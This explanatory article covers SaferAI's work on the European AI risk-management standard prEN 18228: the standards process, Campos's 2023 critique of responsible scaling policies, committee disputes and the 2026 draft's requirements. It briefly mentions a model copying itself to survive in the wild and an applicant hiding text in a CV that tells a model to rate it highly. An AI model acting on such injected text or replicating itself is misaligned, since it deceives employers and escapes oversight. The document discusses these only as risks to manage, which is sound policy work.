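# SaferAI's work on the European risk-management standard for the AI Act

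## What the standards are for and how SaferAI came to help write them

SaferAI is a small French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, which means finding out how an AI system could harm people and reducing that risk to an acceptable level. Its staff help to write a European technical standard, prEN 18228 "AI Risk Management", which companies should eventually be able to use to comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft and becomes "EN" when the standard is finished.) The standard is being drafted in JTC 21, a joint technical committee on AI that two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. James Gealy of SaferAI co-leads the project. Drafts and comments are confidential, so little is public about who wrote what.

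### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act puts heavy duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, education or policing, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements but give little detail on how to meet them. In a guide to standard setting under the Act, Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023) describe how legislators fix the outcome and require state-of-the-art safety engineering, while technical experts specify what that engineering consists of and update it as the state of the art changes.

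Those experts produce a harmonised standard, a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or their sister body ETSI writes at the Commission's request to turn a law's requirements into technical ones. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities and courts presume that a system that complies with it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As the Commission explains in its FAQ on the subject, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof, so a regulator who thinks the system falls short has to show that it does.

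The standard is voluntary. A provider may instead work from the text of the Act, with help from lawyers, handbooks or an industry association's guide, but none of these brings the presumption of conformity, and a regulator may read a word like "acceptable" more strictly than the provider did. Many companies will probably prefer the safer route of following the standard, which makes its clauses worth contesting. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex maps each legal requirement to the clauses that address it, so readers can see any gaps.

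prEN 18228 is there to support Article 9. Under that article a provider must run a risk management system through the whole life of the AI system. It has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for intended use and for foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and repeat the exercise as experience comes in. What remains after the measures is the residual risk, and the provider has to judge it acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 8(1) adds that providers must take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account.

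The other requirements depend on the risk management system. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) called it a "backbone" for them because a provider needs to know its risks before it can decide how much human oversight is "effective" or which statistical properties make its data "appropriate". A lax standard for Article 9 could therefore make the other requirements less strict too.

Pouget and colleagues write that a standard could settle to whom the residual risk must be acceptable, who should make that judgement, when to consult the people affected, and how to estimate the risk. They doubt that the standard will define acceptable risk as a number. Food-safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million and leave a laboratory to check it, because they have decades of experience with the same products. High-risk AI is too varied and too new for that, so the standard will mostly prescribe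 a process, which will need expert judgement to run well. For the same reason, Galisai (2026), in a white paper on the technical side of AI standardisation, proposes two layers, with general standards that lay down process and evidence and sector-specific profiles that set thresholds.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request stating which legal requirements to cover and by when. For AI it circulated a draft in May 2022 and adopted the request on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the final Act appeared, with delivery due on 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC accepted.
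2. A technical committee drafts the text. JTC 21 has five working groups, and the second of them, on "operational aspects", is responsible for risk management. A draft moves on when the experts agree unanimously or, failing that, reach consensus. Commission officials attend as observers and counsellors and do not draft.
3. In the public enquiry, the national standards bodies (each country's member of CEN or CENELEC) comment and vote on the complete draft. Comments often conflict. The working group can look for a compromise, reject a comment and risk a "no" later, or cut the disputed passage, which may leave part of the request uncovered.
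4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee.
6. The Commission checks the standard against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. Only now does the presumption of conformity exist.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the fourth step, the formal vote, for AI standards whose enquiry ends positively, and would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. This shifts influence towards the people who draft the standards, because a good objection raised during a successful enquiry has to wait for a second edition. prEN 18228 went out for enquiry in May 2026.

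The request covers ten subjects: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping through logging, transparency and information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management for providers (including monitoring after sale), and conformity assessment. JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline, but missing it had no automatic consequence. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules apply only once standards and other support tools were in place.

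### Who gets a seat and who votes

An expert who wants to join JTC 21 applies through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France. These bodies run committees that companies, public authorities and civil society can join, typically for a fee. The national committee decides the country's comments and vote, and it can appoint members as experts to the European working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts. A code of conduct requires them to work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel.

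EU law also entitles a handful of European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms or the environment to take part and comment without first joining a national committee, and gives them some money to do it. The consumer organisation ANEC and the trade-union confederation ETUC take part in JTC 21 this way, but SaferAI does not. According to the December edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), about 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, and SaferAI's representatives came as members of national delegations. The newsletter does not name those delegations' countries.

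Only the national bodies vote, so neither route gives an organisation a vote of its own. ANEC can present a consumer position to the committee in its own name, whereas SaferAI's people can argue in the drafting sessions but beyond that have to persuade a national committee that also includes companies.

Critics complain that the system works behind closed doors and that rich technology companies dominate it because they can spare staff for unpaid meetings. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a lack of technical expertise. A small organisation willing to pay an engineer to do the drafting may therefore have more say in such a committee than its size would suggest.

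### SaferAI, Campos and Gealy

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI in 2023. According to the funding platform Manifund, it aims to create incentives for safer AI through better risk management, by researching risk assessment and developing methods and standards. It also rates the risk management of leading AI developers and advises governments and companies. Manifund's page lists six senior staff, including Campos and Gealy, but doesn't give a total headcount.

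SaferAI told Manifund that it had several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field but could not publish a full list. Some of the money can be traced through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations, largely for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. SFF (2023) listed $325,800 from Tallinn for a "Campos Safer AI Project", evidently the same venture at its start. SFF recommended another $95,000 in 2024. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $311,000, of which $111,000 depended on matching donations from others. The 2024 and 2025 awards were for general support, so they do not show what the standards work costs.

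Adam Gleave, who allocated a grant to SaferAI through Manifund, praised it for quickly becoming a reputable source on risk management and standards. But he wrote that its leadership was inexperienced and that ratings, standards and policy advice together were a lot for a young organisation to coordinate. According to the same page, most of the senior people had gained their experience in neighbouring fields.

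Campos has a background in AI. In 2021 he worked for a year at a start-up building on large language models. He also co-founded EffiSciences, a French organisation that trained students in AI safety. SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025) lists him as chief executive and executive director in April 2025, while his undated OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, lists him as founder and board member, possibly because his role later changed. Both describe him as a technical expert at CEN-CENELEC and at ISO/IEC, its international counterpart.

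Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer in the American and European space industries, working in testing and operations at Northrop Grumman, Airbus and elsewhere. His OECD profile, *James Gealy*, mentions testing and launching spacecraft that resupply the International Space Station, and training satellite operators. This background is useful for the standard because Article 9 belongs to product-safety risk management, which is about a product harming people, and somebody who has prepared spacecraft for launch has practised a version of it.

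Sources also describe his role differently. AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* calls him "co-project leader" of the European risk-management standard. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the announcement of a podcast on 20 May 2026, describes him as "co-editing" it, and the OECD profile describes him only as supporting the work. These descriptions are compatible, since people who lead a standards project often edit its text too. None of them implies that he controls the content, which the other experts must still agree to.

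The dates are less clear. A 2024 fellowship page of the Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit, already describes Campos as involved in CEN-CENELEC, so he had probably joined by then. None of the three biographies gives a date for when Gealy joined or became co-leader, though Z/Yen described him as co-editor by May 2026. Renaud di Francesco, who chaired the JTC 21 task group in charge of the risk-management standard, died suddenly at the end of 2024. The February edition of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported his death and named no successor. Gealy could have taken over in the months that followed, but this is a guess, and chairing a task group is not necessarily the same job as leading the project.

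### A standard for other systems than the ones SaferAI worries about

SaferAI's main concern is severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include large language models. It rates the developers of those models. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI had scored companies' frontier safety frameworks, their policies for managing severe risks, against 65 criteria and found them weak. SaferAI's research also tries to quantify how much such models could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

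The JTC 21 standards cover high-risk systems, while general-purpose models have separate obligations under the Act and a separate Code of Practice, which is also voluntary but gives no presumption of conformity. The two areas overlap when, for example, a company builds a hiring tool on a large language model. The company then provides a high-risk system and has to follow Article 9, but it will mostly look for unfair rejections of good applicants, not for ways the model could help bring down a power grid.

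Published statements by SaferAI's people only indirectly explain why it puts staff time into this committee. Foresight Institute's *Simeon Campos* describes his work in the standards bodies as risk management "particularly for large language models", which suggests that he hoped to carry his main concern into them. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) argued more generally that companies neglect safety because other things come first, and that regulation moves it up their list of priorities. He had been surprised to hear from company representatives how much higher a priority the Code was than any voluntary commitment. He was speaking about general-purpose models and did not mention JTC 21, but the argument applies at least as well to a standard that carries a presumption of conformity. SaferAI could also have a longer-term reason. The Commission may later request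 standards for other parts of the Act, and whoever drafts those will have the first risk-management standard to start from.

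## What SaferAI argued for while the standard was drafted, 2023 to 2025

The committee's rules keep its drafting sessions confidential, including what SaferAI's people said in them. But in October 2023 Campos published a long essay on how he thought AI risks should be managed. It criticized the responsible scaling policy (RSP), the early form of the frontier safety framework. He wrote that he had spent about ten months in CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars, so he joined around the start of 2023. The essay is the fullest public account of the views he brought to the committee, though it isn't about prEN 18228.

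### The case against responsible scaling policies

The evaluation nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a developer's statement of the level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which continuing to deploy or scale up would be too dangerous. Anthropic had just adopted an RSP.

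Campos thought RSPs should start by setting an acceptable level of risk. Risk management, as he described it, means demonstrating that a risk is below a level fixed beforehand. The company sets that level in terms of likelihood and severity, searches systematically for threats, estimates each one, and changes the system until the estimates fall below the limit. It then keeps monitoring and informs the people exposed to the risk. Under an RSP, a developer tests whether a model has some dangerous capability and adds protections if it does, but doesn't state how much risk remains when the model passes.

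To make the point he set METR's elements beside ISO 31000, the general international guidelines on risk management.

| Element of an RSP | Counterpart in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: test results that would make further scaling unsafe | Risk criteria: how much risk to take, and how to measure likelihood and consequences | A threshold stated as a likelihood, and so any argument that a model which passes is safe |
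| Protections and evaluations | Risk analysis and evaluation, covering scenarios, uncertainties and how well controls work | A systematic search for risks, including those from several capabilities combined |
| Response: pausing if protections fall behind | Risk treatment, which can mean stopping the activity | A target that would show when protections are sufficient |
| Accountability | Monitoring, recording and reporting | Rather little, though Anthropic planned to report only after deployment |

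Campos ranked the missing thresholds as the worst failure. In its policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that a model at ASL-3, the third of its safety levels, could survive in the real world by copying itself. Campos objected that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and that if it happened, nobody could tell whether bad management or bad luck was to blame. METR had suggested as a possible limit the point at which most people with a life-sciences degree could, with a model's help, match specialists at developing a bioweapon. Campos argued that without a criterion such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, one can't say whether it would be acceptable if only a tenth of them could.

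The next problem in his ranking was the lack of any process for making the list of risks comprehensive. He wrote that nuclear accidents had repeatedly taken forms engineers did not expect, and that engineers had thought the Chernobyl accident impossible. He had also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several gave answers above 1%, and some went up to 5%. An informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it shows that some informed people did not regard the risk as covered.

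Finally, Campos objected to what he called the "white knight clause". METR's version allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if it believed that less careful competitors would otherwise create more danger. Campos argued that every company sees itself as the good one, so any company could invoke the clause. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form.

The demand for numbers came largely from nuclear safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years, and the best plants, by the figures Campos cited, reach about one in a million. But he also wrote that people understand how reactors fail but not how large language models work. He accepted that a probability for a language model would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement, and pointed out that the nuclear industry also had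 little failure data when it began estimating such risks in the 1970s, and improved by repetition. An explicit estimate at least gives outsiders something to dispute, but it can also make a guess look more reliable than it is. Campos hardly discusses this danger in the essay.

Few defenders of RSPs claimed that the existing ones were enough. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea of RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. He still believed that good policies could reduce risk dramatically, and that even Anthropic's preliminary one made a pause more likely if protections were not ready in time.

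In the main reply under the essay, a commenter who had argued for RSPs at length elsewhere wrote that Campos had spent nearly all of it on a point nobody contested. Their main disagreement was political, and neither had much evidence about how legislators would behave. The commenter thought that putting RSPs into law now would make it easier to pass something stricter later, and that Campos could disagree only if he expected AI to advance so fast that legislators would never get another chance. Campos did think there was little time, but he also expected companies to push a weak version on policymakers, who would like it because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and capability.

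Later events gave more support to Campos's view of the white knight clause. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far to a policy that had tied capability levels to required protections and included a commitment to pause. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal account from inside the company, concedes a move away from "hard commitments". It adds that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A company cannot rewrite a harmonised standard by itself, which is a good reason for someone with Campos's views to work on one.

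### Whose risk the standard should manage

ISO 31000 was an awkward benchmark for someone helping to write a standard under the AI Act, because it defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and the harm that counts under Article 9 is harm to people.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants. In organisational risk management, the company that sells it would ask what this could cost in lawsuits and lost customers. If rejected applicants rarely find out why, that cost may be small. In product-safety risk management, the harm to the applicants counts even if they never find out.

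The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, pressed this distinction on the drafters in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, and calls this fundamentally different from protecting individuals. It recommends using standards for other regulated products as a reference, with additions to cover the way software changes over its life and fundamental rights, which standards for lifts or toys hardly have to consider. It also says providers should have to show by testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk measures work.

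By February 2024, JTC 21 had adopted the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, as a European standard. According to Genorma's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), it offers guidance that any organisation can adapt to its context. The Joint Research Centre pointed out that guidance cannot bring a presumption of conformity, so this text could not provide one for Article 9.

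JTC 21 still had to decide whether to write the new standard jointly with ISO/IEC. It normally preferred international work because this saved time and kept European rules close to those elsewhere. It was developing its logging standard under ISO leadership, for example. But in 2024 it declined joint development for risk management and for the trustworthiness framework, citing "the specificities of the European context", as ETUC reported that September. The committee did not publish a more detailed reason, but the Joint Research Centre's objections are a plausible explanation. The decision left Europeans free to put harm to individuals first, but it also meant more drafting from scratch and possibly a second set of procedures for companies that sell worldwide.

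In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asked whether the committee still relied too heavily on ISO work. The European Commission (2025) replied that it wanted standards to cover every element of the Act's requirements, and that its request to the standards bodies had clear provisions on this.

There is no public record of how SaferAI's experts argued over joint development, but Campos called the ISO texts insufficient in his essay. He reported that most European standards experts considered them weak, and that specialists from industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak. He argued that RSPs failed to meet even the minimum set by these texts.

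Even so, using ISO 31000 as the benchmark weakens part of Campos's argument. He wrote that ISO's approach ensures that protections bring risk below an acceptable level. But ISO 31000 consists of guidelines, and the passages he quoted allow an organisation to retain a risk by informed decision, increase it to pursue an opportunity, or share it through insurance. Insurance may save the company from bankruptcy without preventing the accident. A developer could also set very permissive risk criteria, since they only have to suit its objectives. Campos listed this link to objectives among ISO's advantages, giving "build human-level AI" as the objective. An RSP with an explicit but reckless threshold could have passed his comparison.

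Campos's procedural criticisms still hold, because setting criteria before looking at results and searching systematically for risks are part of product safety as well as ISO 31000. His nuclear examples also already concern harm to the public. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) later compared frontier safety frameworks with the same two ISO texts, but also considered ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety in product standards. Guide 51 suits Campos's purpose better because it focuses on harm to people.

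The European draft focuses on risks to people. Its scope, as given by StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*, excludes risks faced by organisations and requires objective acceptability criteria without fixing acceptable levels. That is roughly half of what Campos had demanded of AI developers. By September 2024, the working group had found risk acceptability hard enough to create a separate subgroup on it, along with others on terminology and on fitting the standard to existing risk management frameworks. No public evidence connects the outcome to SaferAI in particular.

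### What SaferAI wants from the wording

SaferAI has described its drafting aims only briefly. In 2026 it advertised for a Standards Researcher to help write standards at ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and the American standards institute NIST. The AI-written summary of the job on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* includes "advocating for precise, effective language" in committees and analysing what the language would mean in practice. The phrase may not be SaferAI's own, but it fits the complaint in Campos's essay that vague terms leave companies "wiggle room".

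In a European standard, precision starts with the verb. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Take an invented clause, which comes from no draft:

> The provider should consider whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The provider of a hiring tool could ignore this and still comply with the standard. If "should" becomes "shall", the provider has to consider the matter, but a line in the minutes of a meeting would probably be enough to prove it. A stricter version might read:

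> Before testing, the provider shall record the largest difference it will accept in wrongful rejection rates between age groups, and shall not release the system if the measured difference is larger.

An auditor can now check that the figure was set before the tests, compare it with the results, and find out whether the company released the tool even though it fell short. The company can no longer see a bad result and then decide it is acceptable. It could still set a far too generous figure, or test on applicants who make the tool look good. Preventing this would take further clauses, for instance on justifying the figure and choosing the test data.

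Specific wording also has drawbacks. This clause is of no use for an AI system that controls machinery, and JTC 21 is writing for many sectors at once. The Joint Research Centre warned that too many requirements would be highly counterproductive, especially if they were abstract or open-ended. It wanted the standard to let providers choose their risk measures, but to be explicit about the process, the outcomes and the decision criteria. A drafter who shares SaferAI's aims could do a lot within those limits.

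There is no record of how Gealy argues about particular words. When Z/Yen announced his podcast interview, it said the Challenger disaster had inspired the lessons on risk and quality management that he brings to AI standards. Campos had used the same accident in his essay, quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the signs of damage that engineers had seen on earlier flights. Feynman argued that surviving a defect several times does not make it safe. By that reasoning, a risk-management standard should treat small failures as evidence about large ones and should not accept a clean record as proof of low risk.

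### Long meetings and missed deadlines

Improving the wording of a standard requires people who can attend the meetings. For the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts about their experience of the work. Those from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers had the resources. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money, and were often frustrated. Gornet also found that standards bodies avoided hard choices about values by keeping the text general, so a standard could end up repeating the principles it was supposed to make concrete.

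Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reached a harsher conclusion in *Bias baked in* (2025), based on public documents and interviews with more than ten participants. It names Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies deeply involved, and accuses them of creating permissive standards that could hollow out the Act. Gornet's account of unequal resources supports the claim that these companies were deeply involved, but it is harder to establish from outside the committee whether they got weaker text.

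SaferAI shares features with both groups. It is a nonprofit, but it pays Gealy as its standardisation lead, and in 2026 it advertised a full-time post with two to six trips a year to standards meetings. This gives it some of the continuity that Gornet's civil society interviewees lacked, though it doesn't have the staff of a multinational.

The committee was also divided in other ways. In slides for a Danish event, its chair, Hallensleben (2025), listed fundamental differences between safety and security specialists, EU and non-EU companies, AI providers and the organisations deploying their systems, and large and small firms. He also named attempts to "re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" as a problem. Smith, who edited the quality-management standard, wrote in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that hundreds of experts from 35 countries were taking part. Smith called the committee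 the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community had seen. Broad participation makes a standard more legitimate, but it also means more people object to any disputed wording.

The risk-management standard moved slowly from the start. In May 2024, less than a year before the Commission's deadline of April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the working group was reaching agreement on the table of contents after a full-day meeting in Berlin. The committee's August 2024 dashboard listed Renaud di Francesco as the standard's editor, so the project lost a central drafter when he died a few months later. During 2025 CEN-CENELEC dropped a later target of August 2025 for the AI standards, and Smith reported that adoption would come in 2026.

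### The dispute over speeding up

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, stopped registering new projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the comments from the public enquiries. This temporarily ruled out a separate European standard on general-purpose AI models, SaferAI's main concern.

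The boards made the more contentious decisions in mid-October. They allowed publication without a formal vote and asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments".

CEN-CENELEC defended the measures as a way to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Every draft would still pass through its working group and a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. It's a reasonable argument for companies facing high-risk rules in August 2026 with no harmonised standard to follow, and for anyone who feared that the missing standards would become an excuse to postpone the law.

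Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, called the decision unprecedented and reported strong opposition from the specialists involved. A day later, leaders of several of the standards sent a letter asking for the consensus process to be reinstated. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they believed that using handpicked experts violated the standards bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Committee members also warned that the measures could have serious unintended consequences, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS.

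The critics' case is strongest when the measures are considered together. An expert outside the small group would not see the text until it was nearly finished, and could then only comment on it. If the expert objected after a positive enquiry vote, the objection could not be addressed until the next edition. National bodies could still vote no, but they would have to reject the whole text to fix one bad clause. The committee's chair responded with an implementation plan, prepared with the working-group convenors and project leaders, and ETUC said the plan took the concerns into account.

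SaferAI appears to have taken no public position. MLex's summary of the letter does not name the signatories, so Gealy's role in the project is not evidence that he signed. The risk-management draft was probably not one of the six fast-tracked texts. CMS said those texts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and ETUC reported in November 2025 that the ordinary working group was still going through the risk-management text clause by clause. The group had dealt with requests to reconsider the definitions and the general requirements for a risk management system, and had reached the clause on the risk management process.

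## What the 2026 draft requires and where it stands

The working group finished its text in December 2025 and, as ETUC reported, sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The 71-page draft went to the national standards bodies on 7 May 2026. Working drafts stay confidential, but anyone can buy the enquiry version. DIN, the German standards body, sells a German and English edition from €173.40 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

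iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a free preview of the draft on an online standards shop, contains the contents list, the introduction, the scope and most of the definitions. It leaves out clauses 4 to 12, which contain the requirements. The preview gives only the headings of those clauses, which show the steps and their order but not whether the text uses "shall" or "should".

The introduction places the draft in product-safety risk management, and much of its text comes from the medical-device field. The draft takes its definition of "risk management file" from ISO 14971, the medical-device risk-management standard, and its definitions of "risk management" and "severity" from a guide for writers of medical-device standards. Its clauses also follow nearly the same order as those in ISO 14971, with one on testing added. One page of an annex covers ISO 31000, which Campos used as his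 benchmark in 2023.

The scope narrowed late in the drafting. In February 2026 ETUC still described a document about effects on individuals, organisations, markets and society, but said a revised scope was awaiting approval. The enquiry draft is for organisations that provide AI systems, and it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can hurt people or interfere with their rights.

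### What counts as a risk

The draft, like the Act, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it takes its wording from ISO/IEC Guide 51. According to one note, the probability includes people's exposure to the danger and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. According to another, severity need not be a number, so a provider could presumably sort harms into "minor" and "serious".

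JTC 21 changed Guide 51's definition of harm by removing damage to property and the environment as harms in their own right and adding interference with fundamental rights. An interference counts as harm even if it causes no further damage. For example, someone who reads your personal data without your consent interferes with your right to privacy, even if you never find out.

The draft starts from the AI Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers uses outside the intended purpose that can result from foreseeable behaviour. JTC 21 added a note that such misuse can be intentional. As well as honest mistakes, a provider of hiring software therefore has to consider a recruiter who deliberately uses the scores to screen out older people, and probably an applicant who hides text in a CV telling the model to rate it highly.

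"State of the art" means what is currently and generally accepted as good practice in the field, which need not include experimental research. This protects a small company from being faulted for missing a paper published last month, but accepted practice can fall well behind what AI systems can do.

### The process, applied to a CV-screening tool

Imagine a company selling a tool that reads CVs and scores them, so that employers can invite the applicants with the highest scores.

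The company starts with its risk acceptability criteria, the rules for deciding whether a risk is low enough to accept. The scope requires these criteria to be objective. Judging by the headings of clause 4, management needs a policy for setting them, and there are separate processes for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. The clause also covers staff competence, a risk management plan and the file for the company's records.

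Risk analysis comes next, in clause 6. The company describes the tool's intended purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the characteristics that could create risks. It then identifies hazards and works out how they could lead to harm. The contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) includes a table that connects hazards, risk scenarios, hazardous situations and harms. The row below is an invented example for the CV tool, in which the meaning of "risk scenario" is inferred from its place in the chain and the other three terms follow the draft's definitions.

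| Term | Meaning | In the CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model learned from past decisions in which older applicants rarely got interviews, and gives them lower scores |
| Risk scenario | The course of events that brings people into contact with the hazard | An employer sets the tool to reject everyone below a certain score, and nobody reads the rejected CVs |
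| Hazardous situation | A circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard | A qualified 58-year-old applies, and the tool scores her CV |
| Harm | Injury to health, or interference with fundamental rights | The tool rejects her because of her age, which interferes with her right to non-discrimination |

Splitting the chain into steps helps the company find where to interrupt it. It could retrain the model, forbid automatic rejection, or have a person check low-scoring CVs.

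The company then estimates the risk, for example by running the tool on old applications and counting how many qualified people it rejects in each age group. It presumably compares this estimate with its criteria in the evaluation step. Clause 8 covers testing, with headings for a test plan, monitoring and reporting, and tests in real-world conditions, such as a trial with one employer. Applicants in such a trial might have to give informed consent. Testing comes after evaluation in the contents list, but the process is iterative according to the introduction, and a company could hardly estimate this risk without test results.

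Risk control follows a hierarchy. The headings don't give the ranking, but Article 9 of the Act puts design first, then other control measures, then information and training for the organisations using the system. For the CV tool, this would mean retraining the model first, then adding human checks, and only then relying on a warning in the manual. The company verifies that its measures work, evaluates the residual risk and checks that its risk control is complete.

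The draft has a separate clause on overall residual risk. Small disadvantages for older applicants, disabled applicants and people with foreign names might each be acceptable alone, but together they could exclude many people.

The tool can go on sale after a review, but the work continues. Clause 12 has headings for collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. An employer in another country might have applicants very different from those in the tests, and complaints might reveal a problem that the company missed.

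### Who decides what is acceptable

The draft requires criteria but does not set levels for them. In the following example, which uses invented figures, providers A and B sell identical tools, and both define "wrongful rejection" as the tool turning down a qualified applicant.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity assigned to a wrongful rejection due to age | Serious | Moderate |
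| Largest accepted gap between applicants over 50 and younger ones | 2 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections among younger applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Wrongful rejections among applicants over 50 | 15% | 15% |
| Measured gap | 5 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Consequence | Must reduce the risk | Can accept the risk |

If 10,000 qualified people over 50 apply through each tool in a year, the gap denies 500 of them a fair chance. Provider A would have tolerated at most 200 such cases, and Provider B up to 800.

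Provider B would have to defend its figure. The draft ties acceptable risk to the "current values of society", so commercial convenience isn't enough to justify a figure. An annex discusses the evidence behind the criteria. Anti-discrimination law applies to both companies whatever their criteria. But the standard contains no figure that an auditor could cite if they thought eight points was too many.

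This arrangement makes sense for reasons besides the variety of systems the standard has to cover. Medical-device makers already work this way under ISO 14971, which also requires objective criteria and leaves the levels to the manufacturer. If JTC 21 chose a number, a committee of technical experts would be deciding how much discrimination Europeans should put up with. The weakness is that the company now making the decision earns money by selling the tool. Sector-specific limits of the kind Galisai proposed would be better where regulators know enough to set them.

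Fundamental rights are the hardest case. The draft distinguishes qualified rights, which others may lawfully limit under certain conditions, from absolute rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency. It's hard to say what probability of violating an absolute right would be acceptable. Annex C advises on criteria for interference with rights and, according to DIN, on judging how extensive an interference is. But the annex is "informative", so providers don't have to follow it.

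Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether it was risky to leave rights to private standard-setters. In its reply of 8 January 2025, the Commission conceded that rights in a product-safety law might look like a new challenge, but said its request to the standards bodies called for an inclusive process and expertise in fundamental rights. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has since interviewed providers and users of high-risk AI, including in employment. According to ETUC's summary, the agency's report shows that a rights-based approach is feasible. That makes it harder to justify a vague standard by saying that rights are too difficult to assess.

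Trade unions have worked on the draft from inside the committee. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, an ETUC task force sent joint comments during an internal ballot in June 2025 and wants the standard to reflect workers' needs and contain strong safeguards. In its slides from a January 2026 event, included in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC also names forced labour and human trafficking as examples of the limits of standardisation.

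The draft's definitions describe consultation as useful when setting acceptability criteria, and they allow "proxies" to represent the people affected. The examples include advocacy groups, legal representatives and independent experts, but not trade unions. A definition can't create a duty to consult, so any requirement for providers to consult workers would have to be in the operative clauses.

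Companies' comments on the draft, prEN 18228, are not public. They could fairly complain that it depends on unfinished work. To comply with it, a provider also needs parts of prEN 18229-1, which at the time covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July 2026, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal Portail Qualité, listed these topics as three separate drafts, so the draft's reference to prEN 18229-1 will probably need correcting. It also lists a planned checklist for AI risk management and a planned report on assessing effects on fundamental rights, which may give providers more practical help.

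### Close to SaferAI's aims, but possibly not because of SaferAI

Much of the draft matches what Campos asked of AI developers in 2023. It requires providers to have acceptability criteria, search for hazards systematically, and monitor the product after its release. The draft is about harm to people, and it includes a note on intentional misuse that an organisation worried about attackers would welcome.

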